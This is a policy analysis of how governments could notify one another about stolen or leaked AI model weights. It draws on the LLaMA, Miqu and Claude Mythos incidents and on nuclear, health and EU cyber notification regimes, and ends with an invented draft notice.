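The LLaMA leak probably did not meet NIS2's general test. Meta's services kept running, and it was already giving the model away to researchers, so it lost few if any sales. The European Commission's rules for cloud companies are stricter because they also cover the loss of trade secrets. Meta had shared the weights only with approved researchers, so it could have argued that they were still secret. But that argument weakens as a company gives its weights to more people. Mistral would have had the same difficulty, since Mensch said it had distributed the old model "quite openly". Public guesses about Miqu would have mattered less under NIS2, because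 the duty to report falls on the company, which could check the files for its own watermark.

The draft decision instrument gives the clearest answers. Anyone could download LLaMA (question 1), no open-weight model was known to match it (question 3), and the leaker had posted it publicly (question 4). The answer to question 2 is also yes, but only because an untested model counts as dangerous under the instrument. Meta's announcement described tests for bias and toxicity, but none for whether the model could help with weapons or attacks on essential services.

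Miqu gets two yes answers even before Mensch's confirmation, because its abilities were untested and it was posted publicly. After his confirmation, the answer to question 1 is a clear yes. Question 3 is harder to answer because early users compared Miqu with Mixtral on general benchmarks, which are a poor guide to dangerous abilities.

### Was the draft instrument too sensitive?

In hindsight, both notices look like false alarms. Three months after the LLaMA leak, the senators' examples of its use were a Stanford chatbot, which its makers took down for giving wrong and troubling answers, and automated conversations on Tinder. The senators feared fraud and cybercrime but cited no case of either involving LLaMA. Unreported misuse may have occurred.

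The notice about LLaMA would still have been defensible on 6 March 2023. Nobody had released such a capable model to the public before, and few people knew how to test one for serious dangers. A confidential message to other governments would have taken little effort. The case for a notice about Miqu is weaker, because by January 2024 the public had used models of similar ability for months.

Both results depend too heavily on the rule for untested models. Requiring at least one yes to question 2 or 3 would not have helped on its own, because an untested model already gets a yes to question 2. A better correction would let officials answer no for an untested model if a clearly stronger one had already passed tests for the same dangers. They would have had few test results in 2023, but in 2026 they could quickly rule out a model as weak as LLaMA. With both changes, a leak of LLaMA would no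 longer require a notice.

### What a notice could have added

A notice would have come too late to warn anyone of either leak. For a model that is not on the always-notify list, the deadlines proposed for the draft instrument add up to four days. If Meta had reason to suspect a breach on 3 March, the notice could have arrived as late as 7 March. By then LLaMA had been spreading for four days, and The Guardian had reported the leak. For Miqu, even if a breach had been suspected on the day of the upload, France could have waited until 1 February, the day after Mensch posted about the leak on X.

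An official in another country could have learned of either leak from the internet as soon as the developer's own government did. Finding out whether the files were genuine would have been harder. In LLaMA's case, a technician who found the link to Meta's server had strong evidence, but only while the link worked. The Verge's report of 8 March, five days after the leak, cited an engineer who had found that the leaked files matched Meta's official ones. With Miqu, people spent about three days guessing what the model was, and some thought they might have a current commercial model.

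Authentication can also reassure people. Mensch said in his post that the model was old and that the copy was quantised. A government could likewise tell others that a supposed leak was fake. Fake leaks may become a common problem, since anyone can upload a file and claim that it is a stolen frontier model.

The four-day timetable is too slow for a public leak. Within 24 hours of the developer's report, the developer's government should send a short message saying whether the files are genuine, not genuine or still being examined. An assessment of the model's abilities could follow. After a covert theft, the most valuable part of the notice would instead be the news that the theft had happened.

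The leaks also involved more than one country. Meta is American, but it had offered LLaMA to researchers around the world, and the leaker could have been in any of their countries. Miqu had links to at least two states and possibly three:

- France, where Mistral is based
- the United States, home of Hugging Face and of Meta, whose Llama 2 was the starting point
- the customer's country, which Mensch did not name.

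If the customer was in Germany, for instance, German police could have questioned the employee, but only Mistral could have confirmed what the file was. Under a rule that required the state where the leak occurred to notify others, Germany would have had to send a notice about a French model it could not authenticate. The developer's state should therefore send the first notice by default, and the state where the leak occurred should add what it learns.

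### Claude Mythos Preview: access without a copy

An incident in April 2026 involved a far more capable model but no reported theft of weights. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access to only a limited number of companies. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks.

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of the announcement. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays that they had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

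One member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), the group used information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where to find the model. Hackers had earlier obtained that information from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the access had affected its own core systems or gone beyond the supplier's.

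The draft instrument would not require a notice on these facts. The incident would fail the screening test, because a person who can send prompts to a model does not have its weights. Officials would still need to find out whether the supplier's systems held the weights or only a connection to them. If the systems held the weights and the group could have copied them, the incident would pass the screening test, and a model with such cyber abilities might well be on the always-notify list.

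The instrument would thus have required notices about two fairly weak models and none about the most dangerous of the three. The reason is that Anthropic could cut off the group's access, whereas Meta and Mistral could not recall their files. But according to Bloomberg, the group still had access two weeks after the model's announcement, which would have been long enough to attack a hospital or a bank if its members had wanted to.

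Extending the duty to all unauthorised use would be a mistake, because criminals constantly steal access to commercial models and governments would soon be notifying each other about stolen passwords. The duty could instead be limited to models that a developer has withheld from the public because of their dangers. The developer would report unauthorised use to its own government within 24 hours, and the government would warn other states if the developer had not ended the access within, say, another 48 hours. If the developer had learned of the access only from Bloomberg, even this rule would have produced no warning during the first two weeks.

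## Direct channels or a central secretariat

A state could warn other governments of a covert theft directly, or it could send one notice to a secretariat, the permanent staff of an international body, which would pass it on. This choice affects which governments learn of the theft and whether a warning gets through between governments that barely communicate.

### Three arrangements already in use

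Under the Early Notification Convention, a state may warn affected states directly or through the IAEA, but it must notify the IAEA either way. Article 4 then requires the agency to inform the treaty's parties, its own member states and any other state that may be physically affected. The agency's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna keeps officers on call day and night. National contact points post and read messages on a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies. The agency can ask questions and offer help, but it has no power to withhold news of an accident from other states.

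WHO has more discretion over what it passes on. Article 11 of the International Health Regulations requires it to send other states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a health risk. But unless the reporting state agrees, WHO may not make a formal notice generally available to other states until a further condition is met, such as WHO confirming international spread or control measures being unlikely to work. This rule protects governments from an overreaction to a minor outbreak. It would work badly for stolen weights, because nobody could confirm that a hidden copy had spread, and the secretariat might hold the notice for months.

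The third arrangement is a hotline between two states. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, whose staff exchange routine notices such as advance warnings of missile launches. No third state receives these messages. The exchange has proved fairly durable. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty in February 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under a 1988 agreement.

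### The US-China channel for AI incidents

President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a direct channel of this kind, a government dialogue on AI. But by September the two countries had gone more than two years without official AI talks (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips, which probably made it easier for Beijing to discuss.

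After Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, both governments announced that they had agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put it in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House sentence, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but refers to "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for the technology. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so these two sentences are most of what is publicly known about the channel.

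It is unclear how firm the agreement was. On 3 October, more than a week after the summit, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it. Most likely, the two presidents approved the idea and left officials to work out what it meant.

Bessent gave slightly more detail on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises his description as a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report on the same speech, adds that the coming summit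 in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Global Times account does not mention the incident channel, and neither does AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report of the interview. Officials may have made progress in private, but no later announcement is known, and nothing public suggests that the channel has opened. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

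### What is public about the channel

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reviewed the public statements two days before the Shenzhen meeting and found that they lacked most of the practical details. The accounts of the meeting did not supply them either.

| Question | What the governments have announced |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | A "serious" one, with no definition or list |
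| Must a government report it? | No duty: either side will be able to send an alert |
| Who sends and receives alerts? | No office on either side |
| How fast must they act? | Promptly, with no deadline for an alert or a reply |
| What happens after an alert? | Nothing specified |
| Does a stolen model count? | Not stated |

Before the summit, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the text defined an incident, giving a stolen model as his first example, and who would sit at each end of the channel. His comments to AFP appeared in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

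The theft of an American model would probably count under Bessent's wording of 10 November, since it is serious and involves an American model. The September proposal for incidents affecting national security would cover it too. However, the risks Bessent listed for Brown were uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks, not theft. Theft by a criminal gang comes closest to these, because either country could be the gang's next target. If Washington suspected Chinese intelligence of the theft, it could decide not to call, and no announced rule would stop it.

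The channel may also be meant for reassurance rather than warning. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and asked how one government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. A hotline that prevents such a misunderstanding is valuable even if governments use it only to reassure each other. But a notice of stolen weights warns the recipient of a danger it did not know about, so both governments would have to agree beforehand to use the line for such warnings.

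The usefulness of a direct channel depends partly on who staffs it. The United States and China held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. A White House technology official and an acting State Department envoy led the American side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the other. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's technical agencies attended only in a supporting role. In 2026, US Treasury Secretary Bessent negotiated with Vice Premier He Lifeng. None of these offices is an obvious contact for an urgent call about a stolen model, unless a technical team supports it. Asia Society also reports that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, and attributes this mainly to how the US government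 had staffed it.

### Do hotlines survive tension?

The record of earlier US-China hotlines is poor. In 1998, the two countries agreed on a line between their presidents. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, US diplomats still spent hours trying to get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. A telephone link between the defence ministries followed in 2008.

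In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by suspending the hotline, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The countermeasures China published at the time cancelled three sets of military talks but did not mention the telephone link, so China may simply have stopped answering rather than formally suspending it. The Pentagon said that in February 2023, just after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call between the two defence ministers. The ministries had a telephone link for such situations.

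The two countries agreed to restore the channel in November 2023, after about fifteen months, but UA.News reports that they have made limited use of it since. In September 2026 their governments promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and defence officials met in Washington on 2–3 November to discuss the subject.

The equipment worked, but Chinese leaders withheld contact when the United States offended them. This exasperates American officials, but from Beijing's perspective, a hotline that is always available might encourage the US military to take more risks near China's coast. An AI channel used the same way would fail when relations were worst, and the discovery of a major theft could itself damage relations enough to cut off contact.

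However, all of these episodes concern military or political lines during military disputes. Economic officials kept talking through the freeze, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen met Vice Premier Liu He in Zurich in January 2023. If the AI channel stays with the treasury and the vice premier's office, it may be more durable than a line between generals. Routine use would also help. Russia and the United States exchange launch notices so often that stopping would be a visible political act, whereas a line that is never used can stop working without anyone noticing.

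### What proposed AI agreements would create

Researchers have drafted much more ambitious arrangements than an incident hotline, and some include a central body that could receive notices. Three of the better-known proposals contain little about stolen weights.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. A security audit might reveal that someone could have copied the weights, but the treaty's main obligations do not include telling other states about it.

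Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligent AI, have drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban some research. It too appears to have no clause that specifically requires a member to report stolen weights. The omission matters because a thief with a capable model and some hidden chips could continue training it outside the coalition's control. The coalition's central body would collect information about suspected violations, but a member whose weights were stolen might not think it had a violation to report.

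The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check whether others were keeping an agreement about AI. It does not propose a treaty of its own, so it has no notification clause. Some of its methods, such as monitoring activity at large data centres, might help a secretariat follow up a notice.

These proposals concentrate on what developers and states build. A duty to report stolen weights would be a small addition to either treaty, but it would take effect only if states also accepted the treaty's much larger commitments, which could take a long time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

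### How the two routes compare

A direct call is the fastest way to reach one government but a slow way to reach all of them. Five officials sharing ten-minute calls to 190 governments would need more than six hours, even if everyone answered at the first attempt. A secretariat could post the same text to every contact point within minutes of checking it. Permanent links between every pair of states would also be hard to maintain, since twenty states would need 190 links and all 193 members of the United Nations would need 18,528. The UN's directory of cyber contacts avoids the need for most of these links by giving every participant the same telephone list, but officials still have to call each government.

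Small states have the most to gain from a secretariat, because a busy official notifying countries directly will call the most important ones first. A country with few diplomats and no intelligence partnership might never hear of a theft through direct channels, although its hospitals run much the same software as everyone else's. A secretariat would send it the same notice at the same time as a great power. It might not be able to do much with the warning, which is a reason to offer it help rather than leave it uninformed.

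A secretariat is also better placed to ask questions, as WHO and the IAEA already do. A secretariat for weight breaches could confirm that a notice came from the government named on it, ask for missing facts and spot when two states had reported the same theft. It could not confirm the theft itself unless the developer shared its logs. A government notified by hotline would have the same problem, though one with a good intelligence service could probably verify more.

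A central archive would attract hackers because it would show which developers had lost what, and how soon investigators had noticed. In 2018, for example, the Dutch government said it had caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The organisation had been analysing the poison from an attack in Salisbury, England, which Britain blamed on Russia. Russia, a member of the organisation, denied both accusations.

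Direct notices also carry this risk. If a government warns 100 others, 100 offices hold a copy, and a hacker needs to break into only the least secure one. The secretariat adds one more target, but a more valuable one, because it keeps all senders' notices. It could reduce the damage from a breach by deleting the details of old notices.

Both routes can fail between rivals. A hotline is private, which makes it easier to use for a government that fears embarrassment, but either side can refuse to answer. A secretariat can pass facts between governments that have stopped speaking to each other. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia told the IAEA that its forces controlled the area around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, while Ukraine's nuclear regulator sent the agency its own reports. But a state can leave a central body, as the United States left WHO, and may then be unable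 to send or receive information through it.

### When the suspect is a member

Suppose a developer in Canada finds that someone has copied the weights of its best model, and Canadian investigators suspect the intelligence service of another country, X. Both countries belong to an AI incident body with 120 members. Any such body large enough to be useful would have members that spy on one another.

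| Who is affected | If Canada sends direct notices | If Canada notifies the secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's close allies | They hear first, perhaps within an hour | They hear when everyone else does |
| A small state with few ties to Canada | It may never hear | It hears when everyone else does |
| X | It hears only if someone tells it | It receives the same notice |
| Canada's investigators | They can keep watching the thief for longer | They must assume the thief knows |

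The direct route protects the investigation better, but only if Canada tells very few governments. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of letting the news reach X, telling five allies creates about a 5% chance that X finds out. Telling all 118 members other than Canada and X raises that to about 69%. Leaving only X off the list would therefore do little to keep the news from X, and it would make an accusation that every other member could see.

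Canada might also be wrong about X. A criminal gang could have routed its attack through X's networks, in which case X's police would be best able to seize the servers. A hotline would let Canada raise the question with X privately before other governments took sides, which a secretariat could not offer. The Obama administration reportedly did something similar in October 2016, when it used the link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to warn Moscow about interference in the US election, though the warning may have had little effect.

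Under the central route, the greater worry is X's influence inside the body. If the secretariat could decide whether to pass on a notice, as WHO can, X would press it to wait for better evidence, perhaps through allies on the governing board or its own citizens on the staff. Drafters could prevent most of this by following the IAEA's approach and giving the secretariat no choice. It would check that the notice was authentic and forward it to every member within, say, two hours, without a vote or consultation. X could then reply by the same route.

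Canada would know that X would read the notice, so it might send it late or not at all. The single postponement of up to 14 days, proposed earlier for protecting a source or following a thief, was meant for such cases. Canada would almost certainly tell its allies during that time, while the small state would get no warning. This is unfair, but the governments that know most would probably comply less honestly with a rule that allowed no delay.

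### A mixed design and what it would cost

The best arrangement uses both routes but gives them different tasks. The notifying state would have to send a notice to the secretariat by the deadline, and the secretariat would forward it to all members. The state could also phone anyone it liked, before or afterwards, but a call would not count as a notice. Otherwise governments could call one or two allies and claim to have complied. Rival governments would use hotlines for questions they did not want to ask in front of 120 others.

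The expense of a secretariat is a minor drawback. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works perhaps 33 of them after leave and training. Keeping two on duty would take about ten, or $2 million a year if each cost $200,000. With the 21 notices a year from the earlier illustration, they would have very little to do on most nights. An existing international body with a round-the-clock desk could take on the work for less, and its staff would be more likely to stay in practice.

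The other drawbacks are harder to reduce. If a state reports a breach both directly and through the secretariat, the two accounts may differ, and a recipient may suspect deceit when one is only a later update. Giving each breach a reference number and dating every message would help. Allies would still learn more than other members, because no rule can stop them from talking privately. Some governments will resent that, although they would be worse off with direct calls alone.

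Membership is the harder problem, because a secretariat that the United States and China did not join would seldom hear about thefts from the leading developers. The US departure from WHO makes an early American commitment to a new body unlikely, and China has so far agreed only to a bilateral channel. Other states could start a central secretariat among themselves, with a standard notice form that the US-China channel could also use. In the meantime, the US and Chinese governments could agree on a few lines of text that list stolen weights as a reportable incident and name the office on each side that will respond, without creating a new institution.

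## Keeping sensitive information safe in a notice

If a secretariat forwards every notice to all member states, the thief's government may read it. Other recipients may leak the notice or be hacked. The notifying state therefore has to decide which facts to leave out, which to send only to some governments, and which to hold back for a few days. Existing rules on nuclear material, nuclear accidents, outbreaks and software flaws protect secrets in quite different ways.

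### What a notice could give away

| Information | Who gains from it | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| An unpatched flaw that the thief used | Other intruders, who can attack anyone running the same software | Until most users have installed a fix |
| How the government detected the theft | The thief, who can look for an informant or avoid the same alarm next time | Months for a technical alarm, perhaps decades for an informant |
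| The model's dangerous abilities | The thief, who may not know what the model can do, and criminals who might buy a copy | Until open-weight models catch up, recently well under a year for cyber abilities |
| Where the developer keeps other copies | A second thief, or the first one if the first copy was incomplete | Until the developer moves or better protects them |
| Facts that move share prices | Anyone who trades before the news is public, including officials | Until the developer announces the theft |

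Receiving states have little use for some of the sensitive facts about a theft. Knowing that an informant reported the theft does not help a hospital protect itself, so a notice can leave that out. The location of other copies matters only to the governments of the countries that host them, and the notifying state can call those governments directly.

The flaw and the model's abilities are harder to describe safely, because a description that helps defenders prepare also helps attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, so a flaw stays dangerous until users have installed the fix.

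News that affects share prices is best made public quickly. US rules adopted in 2023 give listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding it is material (important to investors). During those days, officials in a hundred governments could know about a theft before shareholders do. A listed developer should therefore announce the theft at about the time its government notifies other states, unless the government has postponed the notice.

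### How existing rules protect secrets

Under Article 6(1) of the CPPNM (in the Centre for International Law's consolidated text), a state that receives information in confidence from another state must take appropriate measures, consistent with its own law, to keep it confidential. It may pass the information to third parties only with the sender's consent, a condition that the 2005 amendment added.

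Paragraph 2 lets a state refuse to share information on any of three grounds:

- its national law does not permit it to communicate the information
- sharing would "jeopardize the security of the State concerned"
- sharing would endanger the physical protection of nuclear material or facilities.

The national-law ground for withholding information is potentially the widest, because states write their own secrecy laws. If a rule for weights copied it, a parliament could classify everything about AI security breaches, and its government would not have to share any of it. Article 6 also does not require a state to disclose that it has withheld information.

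The Early Notification Convention has no exception for national security. Its only rule on confidentiality, in Article 5(3), lets recipients use the detailed information about an accident without restriction unless the notifying state provided it in confidence. This rule does not cover the short first message, which the IAEA must forward at once. The agency sends the details only on request. A state can therefore ask others to protect the details, but it cannot use confidentiality as a reason to hide the accident. The convention does not specify how recipients must protect confidential details, and the CPPNM is clearer on this point.

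Under the health rules, most of the restrictions fall on the secretariat. Unless the reporting state agrees, Article 11 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) bars WHO from making information from a formal notice generally available to other states until one of these conditions holds:

- the Director-General has declared a public health emergency of international concern
- WHO has confirmed that the disease has spread internationally
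- there is evidence that control measures are unlikely to work, or that the state lacks the capacity to carry them out
- the movement of travellers or goods that may be affected requires immediate international controls.

If WHO intends to share the information, it must consult the state. Once WHO has shared a notice with other states, it may also inform the public, but only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account.

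The restriction on sharing does not apply to what WHO learns from journalists or doctors. This gives governments a small incentive to report an outbreak, because they have more control over the information than if they wait for the press to find it. The conditions for sharing would be unpredictable if applied to stolen weights. A secretariat could justify sharing a notice by arguing that control measures were unlikely to work, because nobody can recall a copied file, or justify waiting by arguing that police might still seize the only copy.

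The most precise rules are the EU's, on when a national response team may delay passing on a manufacturer's report under the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), a team may delay because of what a report contains only if the cybersecurity risks of sharing outweigh the benefits and restrictions on handling the report cannot reduce those risks enough. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

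- The manufacturer expects to provide a fix or other protective measure within 72 hours. If it misses that deadline, the team must share the report.
- The report contains enough detail for someone to build a working attack.
- The team can share a partial version that is enough for other teams to protect their countries.
- The team is the intermediary in a coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and the manufacturer agree when to reveal a flaw.

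A team may also delay sending a report to another team if it has good reason to doubt the other team's security, for instance because hackers have broken into that team's systems.

The European Union's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024) requires a team that withholds a report to tell ENISA immediately, give its reasons and indicate when it will share the report. ENISA normally sees the full report. In a few exceptional cases, such as when sharing details of a flaw would harm a member state's "essential interests", ENISA at first learns only that the manufacturer has made a report and cited security grounds, along with general information about the product and the general nature of the attack. ENISA can then recommend full release if it sees a risk to the whole EU market, but it cannot order it.

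This is the best of the four models for weight breaches. A team can delay a report, but it has to explain the delay to someone outside the country, and ENISA must receive some information even under the strictest exception. But *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), from the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, describes the platform's register of unfixed flaws as "an extraordinary target" in the wrong hands. A secretariat for weight breaches could reduce this risk by collecting the details of a flaw only once a fix exists.

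### The Traffic Light Protocol

EU response teams must consider restrictions on handling before they delay a report. The most familiar restrictions are the labels of the Traffic Light Protocol, which set how widely recipients may share information. The current version, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 2022, defines four labels and a stricter form of amber. The examples in the table are invented.

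| Label | Who may see the information | Example after a theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | An official tells two foreign counterparts on a call that an informant reported the theft |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A response team learns which product has an unpatched flaw |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | A response team receives a warning that it can pass to the hospitals it serves |
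| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not the public | Security specialists receive technical traces of the intruder |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The developer announces the theft |

A recipient who wants to share a notice more widely than its label allows must ask the source for permission. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says the labels are not legally binding and do not override freedom of information laws. A journalist might therefore obtain an amber notice from a receiving state whose law has no suitable exemption.

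AMBER+STRICT, the stricter form of amber, could also cause trouble between governments. It limits sharing to the recipient's organisation, which CISA's guidance for government staff defines as the official's immediate agency. If Canada sent an AMBER+STRICT message to a foreign ministry, the ministry could not forward it to its own country's response team without asking Canada. It could still act on the message, for example by telling hospitals to switch off a program without showing them the document. A secretariat would have a similar problem, because CISA lets the management of an information-sharing group forward AMBER messages to members but requires the sender's permission for AMBER+STRICT ones. A rule for weight breaches should therefore name the offices in each country that count as recipients and give the secretariat standing permission to forward notices.

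### A draft notice in two stages

The form below is an original draft, and the developer and theft it describes are invented. On Monday, 3 May 2027, Larkfield, a Canadian developer, discovers that an intruder has probably copied Larkfield 3, an unreleased model on the always-notify list. The intruder got in through an unpatched flaw in a file-transfer program that many companies use. Larkfield tells the Canadian government at 20:00 UTC, and the government sends the first stage of the notice at 15:00 UTC the next day, within the proposed 24-hour limit.

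| Field | Who receives it | Invented entry | May the state withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage, 4 May** | | | |
| Reference and contact | All states | CAN-2027-01, with a duty officer's number | No |
| Status | All states | Probable theft | No |
| Type of danger | All states | Can attack a large organisation's network without human help | No |
| Protective measures | All states | Install overdue updates, keep backups offline, watch for fast automated break-ins | No |
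| What is missing | All states | Details of a software flaw, until there is a fix | No |
| Model and developer | All states | Larkfield 3, unreleased, from Larkfield | Yes |
| Vulnerable product | Trusted states | Name of the file-transfer program, and advice to disconnect it from the internet | Yes |
| Dates and traces | Trusted states | Access from 19 April to 2 May through six listed network addresses | Yes |
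| Test results | Trusted states | Completed eight of ten simulated network attacks | Yes |
| **Second stage, 6 May** | | | |
| The flaw | All states | How it works, and which version of the program fixes it | Only until there is a fix |
| Dates and traces | All states | The same list, for checking old logs | Yes |
| Corrections | All states | Investigators have confirmed the theft | No |

In the first stage, the fields sent to all states should contain nothing that would do much harm if the thief read it. The dates of access should be left out because they would show the thief how much of the intrusion investigators had found. If the thief had also entered by a second route in March, a notice that mentioned only April would reveal that the route was still open. The type of danger can be included because it describes the model in general terms, without test scores or working methods.

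The form has no field for how Canada detected the theft or where Larkfield keeps its other copies. It also omits the suspect's name and any model fingerprint, which raise separate problems. The fields for all states could be labelled AMBER in the first stage, so that response teams can warn hospitals, and GREEN in the second. The fields for trusted states would be labelled AMBER+STRICT.

Canada would choose the trusted states itself. The rule can allow this because every other state would already have the basic warning. A small group is also less likely to leak the details. At the earlier illustrative risk of 1% per recipient, sending them to ten states creates about a 10% chance of a leak.

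Hospitals in states outside this group could run the vulnerable program for two days without knowing about the flaw, although the thief already knows how to exploit it. That delay may be acceptable, since an early leak could give the flaw to many other attackers. But a software company might take months to produce a fix, so the draft borrows the EU's 72-hour deadline. If there were still no fix by 15:00 on 7 May, Canada would have to give all states the product's name and the advice to disconnect it, but could withhold the technical details of the flaw until a fix was available.

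### When security becomes an excuse

In another version of the case, Canada learns of the theft only from an informant inside the thief's intelligence service, and Larkfield's logs show nothing unusual. Any notice could reveal to the thief that there is an informant, who might then be arrested or killed. Under a clause like Article 6(2) of the CPPNM, Canada could stay silent with good reason.

Now suppose the logs record the whole theft, but Larkfield plans to list its shares in three weeks. Canada could cite the same clause, and other governments could not check the claim without seeing the information the clause lets Canada withhold. An exception broad enough to protect the informant would therefore also let Canada protect the share sale.

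To limit the exception, drafters should drop the national-law ground, since a state can expand it whenever it likes. They could also specify the minimum information that no state may withhold, as the draft form does. That minimum does not include the names of the model and the developer, so a government could warn others without saying whose weights were stolen. This would give an informant some protection in the United States, which has several frontier developers, but very little in a country with only one.

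A deadline for release works better for protecting an investigation than an informant. The single postponement of up to 14 days proposed earlier might be long enough to trace the thief to a rented server, but an informant can stay in place for years. A government could use the time to move the informant to safety, or to search the developer's logs for evidence that would give the thief another explanation for how the theft was discovered, but sometimes neither would be possible.

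Outside review, like ENISA's, would make it riskier for states to give false reasons for postponing a notice. But Canada would not tell a secretariat about its informant when the staff might include people from the thief's country, and even saying that it was withholding a notice would give them a clue. A Canadian judge or inspector with a security clearance could review the reasons instead and publish the number of postponements each year. A domestic reviewer would be less independent, but could still question suspicious timing, such as a postponement that ended the day after a share sale.

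The main objection to all these limits is that states would refuse to join. The Early Notification Convention is some evidence against this, since its 136 parties accepted a treaty that has no security exception and does not let them keep the first message confidential. But they gave up little, because reporting a nuclear accident rarely exposes a spy and other countries can often detect the radiation anyway. They could also still judge for themselves whether an accident was significant abroad. Even EU members, who trust each other far more than rival powers do, have an exception for a state's essential interests in their rules on software flaws.

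The objection is therefore strong against a ban on all withholding, but weaker against requiring a few lines that need not name the model, the developer or the source. The best compromise is to make this minimum content compulsory, allow a single postponement of 14 days, and let a state withhold anything else as long as it discloses in the notice that something is missing. Even then, the treaty might lose some members. If one of them had a leading developer, drafters would have to consider a looser clause, because a strict rule is of little use if it does not cover the countries where the most capable models are.

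Canada might still break this rule to save its informant, and many people would think it was right. But if the theft later became known, the government would have to justify its silence to the states it had not warned. Under Article 6(2), it could instead reply that the treaty had never required it to tell them.

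## Whether a notice should name the suspected thief

The draft notice about Larkfield 3 has no field for a suspect. Within a week, Canadian investigators in that invented case might have a fair idea of who copied the model, and other governments would certainly ask. A name could help some of them, but it is the part of a notice most likely to be wrong and to start a diplomatic dispute.

### Three claims with different evidence

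A government that warns others of a theft could make three separate claims.

| Claim | Invented wording | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Someone took the weights | "An intruder has copied Larkfield 3" | The developer's access logs and network records |
| The intruder left technical traces | "The intruder connected through six listed addresses" | The same logs, and examination of the affected machines |
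| A particular group or state is responsible | "Hackers working for country X probably did it" | Comparison with earlier attacks, records from servers abroad, intelligence sources |

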